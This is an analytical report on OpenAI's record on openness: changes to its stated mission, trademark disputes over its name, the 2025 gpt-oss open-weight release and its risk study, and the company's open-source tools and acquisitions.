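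The only term about open models appeared in a commercial contract, the revised agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the same day. The term allows OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria but does not require it to, and OpenAI needed this permission from Microsoft, an investor.

The new legal form does little for outsiders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, so a university that wanted access to a model could not sue on those grounds. The University of Western Australia's commentary describes the result as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. The attorneys general can still hold OpenAI to the conditions it agreed to, and the safety terms are stricter than most companies accept. But the attorneys general protected the charity's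 control and the safety of OpenAI's products, and evidently did not consider publication part of the purpose they had to defend.

### The mission statement loses its promise to share

American charities must describe their mission in an annual tax return that anyone can read. In early 2026, Simon Willison, the developer who had objected to o1's hidden reasoning, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's returns. The wording changed as follows.

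| Tax year | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to build AI "as part of a larger community", and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
| 2018 | Drops the larger community and the open sharing |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, where before it wanted to help the world build it |
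| 2022 | AI should now benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2024 | One sentence, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; "safely" and the phrase about financial return are gone |

Much of the comment in 2026 was about the loss of "safely", but the promise to share openly had disappeared six tax returns earlier, in the return for 2018. That was also the year OpenAI's Charter warned that it expected to publish less. The phrase about financial return stayed until the tax return for 2023, four years after OpenAI had created a company to provide returns to investors.

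OpenAI dropped the claim that it would share openly from its tax returns before it withheld GPT-3's weights or GPT-4's design, which is some evidence of candour. But few researchers read tax returns, and those who had joined or supported OpenAI because of the earlier wording had no say in the change. A charity must describe its mission truthfully each year, but it doesn't have to keep the previous year's wording.

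### A description or a brand?

OpenAI dropped the sentence about sharing but kept its name, which it has spent ten years trying to own as a trademark. A trademark identifies who made a product. A company therefore can't normally own a word that merely describes the product, because competitors need the word too. American courts make an exception when buyers have come to treat a descriptive word as the name of a single maker, which lawyers call "secondary meaning".

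Ravine bought open.ai in March 2015, hoping to build tools that AI researchers could use to collaborate. He applied to register "Open AI" as a trademark on the day OpenAI announced itself. The US trademark office refused because it found that "open" described his service, a website for sharing information publicly, and he settled for a register that gives weaker rights. The two companies coexisted until 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 and then ChatGPT, and Ravine launched an image generator and a chatbot of his own. In January 2023 the office also refused an application from OpenAI, because the name was descriptive and Ravine had opposed the application. OpenAI sued him that August.

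The case ended in July 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*. OpenAI did not dispute that its name was descriptive, but she ruled that the name had become a brand by November 2022 and barred Ravine from using "Open AI" or open.ai for AI products. She also cancelled his registration because he had shown the trademark office a product that did not exist when he applied, with comments planted by his employee.

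Ravine's claim to be more open than OpenAI did not help his trademark case. In his pleadings he had called his firm "a literally open AI company" from which OpenAI stole the term. The judge took this as an admission that the words described his product, which made it harder for him to claim them as a trademark. By this reasoning, the more accurately a name like "Open AI" describes a product, the weaker the claim to it, until the public no longer understands the name as a description.

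Ravine's experts came closer to researchers' complaint about GPT-4. They argued that "OpenAI" was "confusingly misdescriptive" of what the company sold, according to *OpenAI’s Trademark Win Supported by Rebuttal Expert Joel Steckel* (2025), by Analysis Group, the consultancy that worked for OpenAI on the case. Even if the argument had succeeded, OpenAI might still have kept the name. American law lets a company protect a misdescriptive name once the public knows it as a brand, unless the false description is likely to influence people's decision to buy. Ravine would have needed evidence that customers chose ChatGPT because they thought it was open. The judge decided the case without ruling on whether the name was accurate.

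### What the public takes the name to mean

Neither side commissioned a consumer survey, but Ravine's lawyers obtained OpenAI's internal brand survey from 2023. They argued in *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (Open Artificial Intelligence, 2025) that users did not connect OpenAI's products with its name. OpenAI (2025) answered that the survey had included people who never used its products, and that shoppers can know the brand Hormel without knowing that it makes Skippy peanut butter. OpenAI's expert, Joel Steckel, reanalysed the answers and found that 60% of people who said they had used a product such as ChatGPT recognised OpenAI. The judge agreed that the full survey had polled the wrong people, and noted that courts usually accept figures over 50%.

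The figure is weak evidence even for the question she had to answer, since people who recognised the name in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, may not have known it in November 2022. A judge had already objected to similar reasoning in the Ninth Circuit's *OpenAI, Inc. v. Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc* (2024), where two of three judges upheld an earlier, temporary ban on Ravine's use of the name. Daniel Collins dissented, writing that ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, two weeks after Ravine's first infringing use, and so could not show that OpenAI was a known brand by then. The 2025 order still counts ChatGPT as evidence and dates its announcement to 15 November, but it also relies on DALL·E 2, which had 1.5 million users by September 2022. Ravine appealed in August 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Owner of 'open.ai' Domain Appeals Trademark Suit Loss to OpenAI* (2025) reported.

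The survey measured whether people knew the name OpenAI, but did not ask whether they expected a company with that name to publish its models. It suggests that about four in ten of OpenAI's own users in 2023 did not recognise the company behind the product, and people who don't know the name can hardly feel misled by it.

### The same name in Luxembourg

European judges took the word more literally. OpenAI applied to register its name across the European Union in June 2023. AFP's *OpenAI fails to trademark name in EU* (2026) reported that the EU's trademark office accepted the company's logo but refused the name. In July 2026, the EU's General Court in Luxembourg upheld the refusal.

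OpenAI argued that "open" has many meanings, that it is not a recognised short form of "open source", and that the joined-up word "OpenAI" has no meaning of its own. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Eighth Chamber) 15 July 2026* (2026) rejected this, because under EU law one descriptive meaning is enough to block a name, however many others it has. The judges held that the English-speaking public might understand "OpenAI" as accessible or unrestricted AI, as AI built on open-source principles, or as AI that is transparent or explainable. They relied on dictionaries and the ordinary rules of English grammar, without a survey, so the ruling covers what people could take the name to mean but does not measure how many people do.

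The judges wanted to keep an ordinary phrase free for every company that sells open AI, and a company that published everything would have lost for the same reason. They did not find that OpenAI had misled anyone. OpenAI may still get its European trademark. *OpenAI loses EU trademark fight over its name* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the trademark office can consider whether heavy use has made the name distinctive, the argument that succeeded in California.

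OpenAI gave different accounts of its name in different disputes. It told Musk that "Open" meant sharing the benefits of AI. In the Ravine case it accepted that the name was descriptive, and in Luxembourg it argued that the name described nothing. Lawyers are entitled to argue what each legal test requires, and these tests differed. Still, if OpenAI had been confident in the meaning it gave Musk, it would have had an easy reply to the European judges, who had read the word as a claim about access.

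### What the law enforces

A promise of openness binds a company only if its terms are definite and someone with the right to sue does so in time. Musk relied on a vague clause and sued too late. The attorneys general could have demanded more openness but used their power to protect other things. The researchers who accepted lower salaries in 2015 partly because OpenAI seemed open probably had no claim, since OpenAI had only said it would encourage them to publish.

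OpenAI's founders chose wording that left them discretion, but they could have made a firmer commitment. The certificate of incorporation could have required OpenAI to publish each model's weights within a fixed time of replacing the model, unless an independent body approved an exception. A court or an attorney general could have checked compliance with that.

The law is much better at protecting what a company has already given away. OpenAI published GPT-2 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and those rights survive even if the company changes its mission statement, shareholders or name. That makes such a release better evidence than a promise, at least for the model released, though it doesn't oblige the company to release the next one.

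## gpt-oss: OpenAI's return to open weights in 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2 six years earlier. It kept releasing speech and image tools in between, but gpt-oss was the first time it resumed sharing a kind of model it had stopped sharing.

### From a Reddit answer to a release

Altman had wanted to give away a language model three years earlier, for reasons that had little to do with openness. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he would like to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and that he hoped to do it "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was the company behind a popular free image generator. He wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new competitors to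 raise money. The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) quoted it on his website. OpenAI released no such model in 2022, 2023 or 2024.

By 2025 other companies had released open weights. DeepSeek published R1 in January, and at the end of that month someone asked Altman on Reddit whether OpenAI would release model weights. Newspapers quoted his answer that the company had been "on the wrong side of history". But in the rest of the answer, which Willison (2025) also recorded, Altman said that this was his personal view, that not everyone at OpenAI shared it, and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority".

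Releasing an open-weight model became a higher priority within two months. At the end of March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model in the coming months. Fidelity's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* reported that he planned to consult developers in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region because the company still had decisions to make about the model.

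OpenAI then delayed the release twice. According to Somatirtha's *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*, the second delay came in July, a week before the planned date, when Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests. Altman gave no new date, and heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* called the postponement indefinite. The reason he gave was plausible, since OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had published them. The models came out on 5 August.

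### What OpenAI published and what it kept

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes), which reduces the computing needed to run it. It fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI reported in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, a reasoning model the company was selling at the time, on the main tests of reasoning.

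OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that, unlike Meta's for Llama, lets anyone use, change and sell the work. It also protects users from patent claims by the work's author. However, OpenAI added a short usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Users of gpt-oss can also read the model's raw chain of thought, which OpenAI had hidden from o1's customers and researchers. OpenAI had not trained the model to keep this text presentable, and it hoped researchers would use the text to build their own ways of catching misbehaviour. It advised developers not to show the text to the public, since it could contain false or harmful statements. Outsiders could now test, at least on this model, OpenAI's claim that an untrained chain of thought helps to reveal deception.

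OpenAI withheld the training data and the training code. It described the data in one sentence, as mostly English text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". The Open Source Initiative's definition requires a much fuller account of the data, so gpt-oss is an open-weight model and not open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the necessary detail about data.

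OpenAI accurately called the models "open-weight" in its announcement. The name "gpt-oss" is less accurate, since "OSS" usually stands for open-source software. OpenAI also describes the smaller model as "open-source" on its Hugging Face page. This is a mild case of open-washing. The licence is open-source, but a business that takes the name literally would expect to be able to inspect how OpenAI made the model.

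OpenAI also withheld the base models and released only the finished versions. A company first trains a language model to predict text, which produces the base model, and then trains it further to reason, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers need the base model to study the effect of that second stage or to replace it with their own.

OpenAI also did not release any of its older closed models. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b did better on health questions than GPT-4o, a stronger successor to GPT-4. The risk of misuse was therefore an even weaker reason than before to withhold GPT-3 or the original GPT-4.

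### The worst-case risk study

When OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API, it argued that it could not cut off someone who misused a downloaded model. The same was true of gpt-oss, so before the release OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the larger gpt-oss model. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that the company rated below the "High" danger threshold in its safety rules. It might have added slightly to what existing open models could do in biology, but it was not far ahead of them. OpenAI gave these results as part of its reason for the release.

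Safety researchers mostly approved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company with testing a modified version at all, and with publishing which of its outside reviewers' recommendations it had rejected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, thought the release made the world safer on balance, but he saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been above the "High" threshold.

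Adler also complained that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, failed to do so, and quietly removed the commitment a few weeks after he pointed this out. The study is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was competent to assess the danger and cared about it. It is much weaker evidence of the company's integrity, because OpenAI had broken a promise to run the same kind of test.

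Mowshowitz argued that judging gpt-oss against models that were already free could let danger rise gradually, because each company could release something slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous model available. He still thought this standard reasonable, provided that OpenAI would have cancelled the release after a bad result, which outsiders cannot know.

### Testing the release as a costly signal

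To apply the idea of a costly signal to a release, call a company sincere if it wants outsiders to have its models, and insincere if it wants only the praise. Both expect a gain from being trusted more, which they can value in money because a trusted company finds it easier to hire staff and win customers. The release separates them when

*cost to a sincere firm < gain in trust < cost to an insincere firm.*

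If the first inequality fails, even a sincere company can't afford the release. If the second fails, an insincere company will make it too.

Both companies lose the same sales when customers can get the model for free. Those sales are the insincere company's whole cost, but the sincere company's cost is lower because it values other people having the model. A release is therefore evidence of sincerity only if it loses money. If the gain in trust were worth more than the lost sales, the release would pay for itself, and a company with no interest in openness would make it too.

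The following figures are invented, in millions of dollars, and assume that each release would bring a gain in trust worth 100.

| Model given away | Sales lost (cost to an insincere firm) | Value a sincere firm puts on sharing | Cost to a sincere firm | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated model | 20 | 15 | 5 | Both |
| Model that still sells well | 130 | 60 | 70 | Only the sincere firm |
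| Best model | 900 | 200 | 700 | Neither |

Observers learn about a company's sincerity only when it releases a model that still sells well, because both companies would give away an outdated model and even the sincere one would keep its best model private. Holding the gain at 100 is a simplification. The gain shrinks once observers realise that any company would give away an outdated model, since they then have no reason to trust a company more for doing it. In practice many people don't reason this way, which is why releases that sacrifice little revenue still win praise.

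Altman's 2022 email complicates this example. Suppose that giving away the model that still sells well also hurts competitors, and that this is worth 50 to the company. The cost of release falls to 20 for the sincere firm and 80 for the insincere one. Both costs are now below 100, so both firms release the model and observers cannot tell which one is sincere. The email does not prove that Altman had the same motive in 2025, but it shows that he had seen the commercial advantage of a free model long before he spoke about the wrong side of history.

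A model weaker than the company's paid products can still meet the condition if enough customers would have paid for something of its quality. Many would, because most corporate work does not need the smartest model. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

OpenAI arguably gave up something of value by releasing gpt-oss. It was charging $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini. Nathan Lambert, who builds the open OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated in *gpt-oss*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that the free model would cost at most a tenth as much to run. OpenAI also released raw reasoning text, which it had hidden in o1 partly to protect a competitive advantage. Mowshowitz considered this the main practical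 drawback of the release, since Chinese companies could use the text to train their own models.

The case against gpt-oss as a reason to trust OpenAI is stronger. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so the model it gave away nearly matched one it was about to replace. The free models handle only text, and OpenAI told developers who wanted images or built-in tools that the models on its paid service "remain the best option". DeepSeek's R1 had already been showing its raw reasoning for half a year. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which Mowshowitz priced at between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, a small sum for a company then raising $40 billion. Lambert himself suspected a commercial motive. He suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to make its competitors' cheap models obsolete, or have decided that its advantage now lay in ChatGPT's large number of users rather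 than in its models.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many sales it gave up by releasing gpt-oss, so outsiders can't calculate what the release cost the company. Judging by public information, gpt-oss looks closer to an outdated model than to one that still sells well, so a company that didn't care about openness could have made the same release when OpenAI did.

### How researchers and developers received it

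Lambert was the most welcoming of the well-known commentators. He gave OpenAI "a very strong grade" and concluded that its leaders' fears about open models in 2023 had been overblown. But he thought the company had aimed the release at businesses that wanted to try an "open source AI model", and that researchers would keep using the smaller, easily modified models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He wrote that OpenAI could earn researchers' goodwill by taking more risk and publishing more, such as the base models.

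His colleague Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads the OLMo project, was less enthusiastic. In a statement that GeekWire reported, she welcomed OpenAI's release but said that open weights were not enough without open data, transparent training methods and copies of the model saved during training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all of these, so she was also promoting her institute's own product.

Mowshowitz made the opposite criticism. He thought OpenAI had been right to stop publishing weights, had now "caved under various pressures", and was making a huge mistake by releasing gpt-oss because it would help Chinese companies catch up. The release gave people who had trusted OpenAI for its caution less reason to trust it, and publishing the base models as well, as Lambert wanted, would have given them even less.

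Developers who tried the models disagreed about their quality. One found the larger model clearly better than the leading Chinese open models and much faster. Others called it good at mathematics and programming but poor at nearly everything else. The most common complaint was about the models' weak factual knowledge. On one test of this, the smaller model answered 6.7% of questions correctly, while free models of similar size from Google and the French company Mistral scored between 10% and 12%.

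One user accused OpenAI of removing general knowledge from gpt-oss so that the free model could not compete with ChatGPT. Others suspected that the company had trained it mainly on machine-written text to avoid copyright claims or harmful material. These explanations imply very different motives. Access to the training data would probably have shown which was right, but OpenAI withheld it, so people believed whichever explanation fitted their existing opinion of the company.

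### Downloads, derivatives and routed requests

Despite mixed reviews, people used the gpt-oss models. At the end of 2025, the two models together had about as many monthly downloads as DeepSeek's or Mistral's entire catalogue, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Of the newcomers in the second half of that year, only gpt-oss had begun to shift the balance between American and Chinese models. Meta's ageing Llama models were still far ahead of both OpenAI's and Mistral's at the end of the year. By spring 2026, OpenAI's monthly downloads had passed those of Mistral's entire catalogue, according to *The ATOM Report*.

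Hugging Face's own counters show a similar pattern. At one point after October 2025, they showed 7.35 million monthly downloads for the smaller model and 4.34 million for the larger. OpenAI's speech recogniser whisper-large-v3, which is also free, had 5.84 million in the same period. The comparison is useful because Whisper had been free for years with no noticeable effect on the complaints about OpenAI's name. Automatic downloads inflate all these figures.

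The number of models that other people build from a release is a better guide to whether they find it worth working on. In an undated reading, the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the larger model, listed 62 retrained versions and 21 adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour). It also listed 54 compressed copies, but people make those to run a model on cheaper hardware, so they are weak evidence of research interest. These numbers are small for a model with 3.6 million downloads in the month, and they fit Lambert's prediction that businesses would take up gpt-oss more readily than researchers.

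Traffic on OpenRouter, which measures actual use, showed a different trend. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service, lists gpt-oss among several new open models that won a significant share of requests within weeks of release. By July 2026, though, the five most used models on OpenRouter, by weekly tokens, were all Chinese open-weight models, Axios reported. In August, by Mozilla's count, eight of the top ten had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. These rankings cover a narrow group of users and exclude businesses that run models on their own machines, so they may understate how widely people use gpt-oss.

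### What decides whether developers keep an open model

Mozilla commissioned the research firm SlashData to survey developers in 2026. Of the respondents, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models ended up in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed models did.

Mozilla also asked 1,411 developers what made open models difficult to use. The answers they gave most often, with the share of developers who chose each, were:

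- the cost of computing, 27%;
- security, privacy or legal compliance, 26%;
- maintenance and updates, 24%;
- the complexity of deploying and running the model, 23%;
- a lack of specialised support, 22%.

Only 17% said that the models did not perform well enough.

Mozilla compared developers who had given up on open models with those who still used them. The two groups mentioned cost and compliance, the most common complaints, about equally often, but those who had left were more likely to mention the work of running the models. Mozilla concludes that the problem is the tools, not the capability of the models. It has long championed open software and would like this to be true, but comparing people who left with people who stayed is a sensible way to find out.

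The gpt-oss models worked badly for many users at launch. Interconnects later traced this to setup difficulties caused by an unusual number format and a complicated system for using tools. Havard Ihle ran the larger model on his own benchmark through OpenRouter. It scored 35.5% when OpenRouter chose the provider and 40.2% when he used a particular one. A customer who saw only the lower score might have dropped the model for a fault that OpenAI had not caused. OpenAI had arranged in advance for cloud companies and chip makers to support gpt-oss, which few publishers of open models could do. This probably did more for its adoption than anyone's opinion of the company.

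Mozilla's survey shows that developers have many practical reasons to keep or drop a model, and that a company can gain or lose users without changing how honest they think it is. The survey can't show that trust is irrelevant, because its list of difficulties did not include distrust of the company that made the model.

### No successor so far

OpenAI has apparently not released another general-purpose open model since gpt-oss. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content according to a policy the user writes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), it made them by training the gpt-oss models further. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, revised the same month, permits more open-weight releases, so the contract does not explain the lack of a successor. OpenAI's new models of autumn 2026, from GPT-6 to Images 2.6, were all closed.

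A developer on OpenAI's forum posted a detailed specification for a "GPT-OSS-2", including the languages it should support, under the title *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. In August 2026 OpenAI was still using the year-old gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its new chip, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

A single release becomes weaker evidence of a commitment to openness as time passes. The model OpenAI gave away in August 2025 was close to o4-mini, which it was then selling. By late 2026 the company had released GPT-5 and GPT-6, and giving away a model like o4-mini cost it almost nothing. Releasing a new open model each year, each close to what customers were then paying for, would have continued to cost it sales. Even one more release would have helped to show that the first was part of a policy.

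### Dean Ball and the reaction of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights. On 17 July Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as head of strategic futures, praised the model on X and said he did not think copying from American models could explain its performance. He added that he might himself accept open weights at that level of risk, but was surprised that China's government did (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*).

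The rest of the post caused the controversy. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, as quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He argued that a world dominated by such models could end in "full AI communism", which he described as "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. His concern was partly that a US push for open weights would deter companies from building frontier models, according to Spyglass' *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*, presumably because they could not earn back the cost of training a model when customers could download one nearly as good.

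Altman had reasoned similarly in 2022, when he expected a free model from OpenAI to make it harder for new competitors to find investors. Ball now expected free models from China to do the same to companies like OpenAI. The two positions are consistent, but they don't suggest that OpenAI values openness for its own sake.

Ball was not announcing OpenAI's policy, and Lambert pointed out that Ball personally supported open models, but few readers gave him credit for it. Spyglass observed that many people disliked the argument "in particular" because it came from someone at OpenAI, and Lambert listed Ball among commentators with clear incentives to play down the best open models. These are the impressions of a few writers who follow the industry closely, not a measure of public opinion. But a year after gpt-oss, people in the group with most reason to be grateful for it still saw an OpenAI employee's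 view of open weights as self-interested.

A week later Microsoft organised an open letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models, and 235 companies signed it. Latent Space (2026) reported a rumour that OpenAI would not sign, and then reported that it had. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, listed OpenAI as a later signer. Latent Space also remarked that Moonshot was the only company likely to publish open weights that week.

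## OpenAI's open-source tools and support for maintainers

Since 2016 OpenAI has given away research software, models for images and speech, and tools for programmers, as well as language models. More recently it has offered free subscriptions to people who maintain open-source projects, and has agreed to buy two companies that make open-source tools. Most of its releases use Apache 2.0, the licence of gpt-oss, or the similarly permissive MIT licence.

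| Contribution | Date | Licence | Status | Link to OpenAI's paid products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, a toolkit for training AI by trial and error | 2016 | MIT | Volunteers continue it as Gymnasium | None |
| CLIP, a model that matches images to captions | 2021 | MIT | Free to download | None |
| Triton, a language for programming graphics processors | 2021 | MIT | In wide use | None |
| Whisper, a speech recogniser | 2022 | MIT | Free to download | OpenAI also sells transcription |
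| Codex command-line tool, a coding assistant | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI develops it | Uses OpenAI's paid models by default |
| AGENTS.md, a format for instructing coding assistants | 2025 | Open format | A foundation looks after it | Codex reads it, and so do competing tools |
| Credits and subscriptions for maintainers | 2025–26 | None | Subscriptions last six months | They are the paid products |
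| uv, Ruff and ty, tools for Python programmers | Purchase announced March 2026 | MIT, with Apache 2.0 as an option for uv | OpenAI has promised to support them | OpenAI plans to connect them to Codex |
| Trees and Diffs, components for coding software | Purchase announced November 2026 | Open source | OpenAI has promised to keep them open source | Codex's interface uses them |

### Software that people can use without OpenAI

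Many AI developers rely on Triton without noticing it. To make a model run fast on a graphics processor, programmers long had to write low-level code, usually in CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips. Triton lets them write short programs in a form of Python and automatically handles details such as moving data into the chip's fastest memory. When OpenAI released version 1.0 in July 2021, it reported that about 25 lines of Triton code could multiply matrices, the main operation in a neural network, at peak speed.

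At that point Triton ran only on Nvidia's chips. PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build models, now has a standard compiler that relies on Triton for Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, according to the project. Engineers at PyTorch Conference EU (2026) described adding Triton to vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models, where Triton became the default for a central calculation on AMD chips.

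OpenAI benefits from Triton too. It presumably pays less for processors if Nvidia has real competition, and it ended the 2021 announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But a company can use Triton for years without sending OpenAI a request or a payment.

Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech-to-text model, also runs on a laptop, so a journalist can transcribe an interview without the recording leaving the machine. In March 2023 OpenAI began selling Whisper transcription through its API at $0.006 a minute. The free version competed with this paid service, though OpenAI probably lost few sales to it. OpenAI's next speech-to-text models, released in March 2025, were closed.

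CLIP even helped a competitor. Stable Diffusion, the free image generator that Stability AI launched in August 2022, used CLIP to interpret users' descriptions. Less than six weeks later, Altman sent his email about releasing a language model before Stability did.

OpenAI did not publish the training data for CLIP or Whisper, so both are open-weight models rather than open-source AI. LAION, a volunteer group, assembled its own collection of captioned images so that others could train models like CLIP, and used CLIP itself to discard captions that did not match their images.

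### What happened to Gym

Gym gave researchers a standard way to connect a learning program to a simulated task, such as balancing a pole or playing an Atari game. They could compare results because they were using the same tasks. By October 2022, users had installed Gym more than 43 million times and over 4,500 academic works had cited it, according to the Farama Foundation (2022), the non-profit that now continues the project.

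OpenAI put few resources into Gym after the first release, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. In early 2021 OpenAI gave control of the code to outside volunteers, who found that Gym often no longer installed correctly. They repaired it, wrote proper documentation and redesigned parts of it. In 2022 they moved the work to Gymnasium, a fork that existing programs could adopt by changing one line. OpenAI's original project page, as reproduced by the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, has a notice with instructions to switch because Gym will receive no more updates.

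The volunteers were raising money when they told this story, so they had a reason to stress the neglect. OpenAI also did more than the project's licence required by handing it over. Still, thousands of research groups depended on software that OpenAI had stopped repairing. The open licence kept the program available to them, but unpaid people had to keep it working.

### Tools that lead to the paid models

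A developer runs the Codex command-line tool on their own computer and tells it in ordinary language what to do. The program sends the relevant parts of the developer's files to an AI model, then edits code or runs commands according to the model's replies. OpenAI has published the program's source code, but the models Codex normally uses are closed, and customers pay for them through a ChatGPT subscription or the API.

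Because the program is open source, developers can check which of their files it uploads, fix its faults, or connect it to a different model, including a copy of gpt-oss on their own machine. But outsiders' improvements also make OpenAI's paid models more convenient to use, whereas Triton isn't tied to a product in this way.

AGENTS.md is a plain text file that a programmer adds to a project to tell coding assistants how to work on it, for example which command runs the tests. OpenAI created the format for Codex and released it in August 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that by December more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it, as had competing assistants such as Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. OpenAI then transferred the format to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux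 Foundation.

AGENTS.md is useful to people who use no OpenAI tool. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) gave GitHub's coding assistant the same tasks with and without a twelve-line AGENTS.md file. In a single run of each, the harder task was 44% slower with the file. But over five runs of each, the file cut the median time by 27% on a loosely specified task and by about 9% to 10% on one that involved several files. Griffiths tested only one project, and the foundation that owns the format published the result.

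OpenAI gave up very little by transferring a text format, and it gains when thousands of projects are already set up for Codex. It did lose the ability to change the format on its own to suit its product.

### Free subscriptions for maintainers

Maintainers, who are often unpaid, review proposed changes to an open-source project and fix its bugs. In the year to March 2026, OpenAI supported some of them through a $1 million fund that mostly paid for use of its own API. It then added six months of ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month subscription, worth $1,200 to each person accepted. Under the terms of *Codex for Open Source*, recipients do not have to use Codex, and OpenAI recommends that developers work in whichever tool they prefer.

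Willison (2026) pointed out in *Codex for Open Source* that Anthropic had announced an almost identical offer about a week earlier. Such similar offers, made so close together, suggest that the two companies are competing for influential customers. Maintainers decide which tools a project recommends, and after six months they must pay or give up an assistant they have grown used to.

The offer also includes Codex Security, which looks for security flaws in code. The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro* reported that OpenAI decides case by case who may use it because of the abilities of the underlying model. A small project that cannot afford a security review could gain a lot. But OpenAI sets the terms of access and can withdraw it, whereas it could never withdraw access to Triton or Whisper.

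### Buying the makers of open tools

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, whose free tools have become standard among Python programmers. uv installs the other software a program needs, Ruff checks code for mistakes and formats it, and ty checks that the parts of a program fit together. Astral counted hundreds of millions of downloads a month across the three.

Astral told its users that OpenAI "will continue supporting" these tools. OpenAI (2026) used similar words in one part of its announcement, but elsewhere said only that it "plans to support" them once the purchase is complete. OpenAI was open about its commercial purpose, presenting the deal as a way to speed up the growth of Codex.

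Python developers disagreed about whether to object to OpenAI's acquisition of Astral. One, in a forum thread about the blog post *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, offered to help pay for a fork run by "people with integrity and ethics". Another, writing under the heading *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, compared Astral's contribution to the resources Meta has put into improving Python. In this view, companies invest in Python partly for their own ends, and there is no reason to be angry when they stop. These are two people's opinions, but the first is explicitly a judgement about integrity, made before OpenAI had done anything to Astral's tools.

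The threat of a fork gives OpenAI's promise some force. Astral's licences let anyone copy the current versions and continue developing them, as the volunteers did with Gym. An owner can still release later versions under stricter terms, as the software companies Elastic and Redis did, but risks losing its users to a fork.

In November OpenAI agreed to buy a second company, Pierre Computer. Pierre's Trees library displays a project's folders and its Diffs library highlights the lines that have changed. OpenAI was already using both in the Codex app, and Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* that it will keep them under an open-source licence. Pierre also sold a service where AI agents store the code they write. OpenAI plans to build that service's features into Codex, which would give developers a reason to use OpenAI's product.

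### Why companies give software to foundations

AGENTS.md is one of many projects that companies have handed to the Linux Foundation. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 such donations of AI software between May 2018 and October 2022. He read the companies' pitches to the foundation and their later blog posts, surveyed the maintainers of 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation staff.

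The software was already open source before the companies donated it. What they gave up was control, meaning the power to decide alone how the project would develop. The 16 maintainers rated these motives as important:

- attracting new contributors, 100%;
- wider adoption, 88%;
- the foundation's support services, such as marketing, 87%;
- moving to shared governance, 81%;
- the company's reputation, 75%;
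- faster development, 69%;
- influence over industry standards, 63%.

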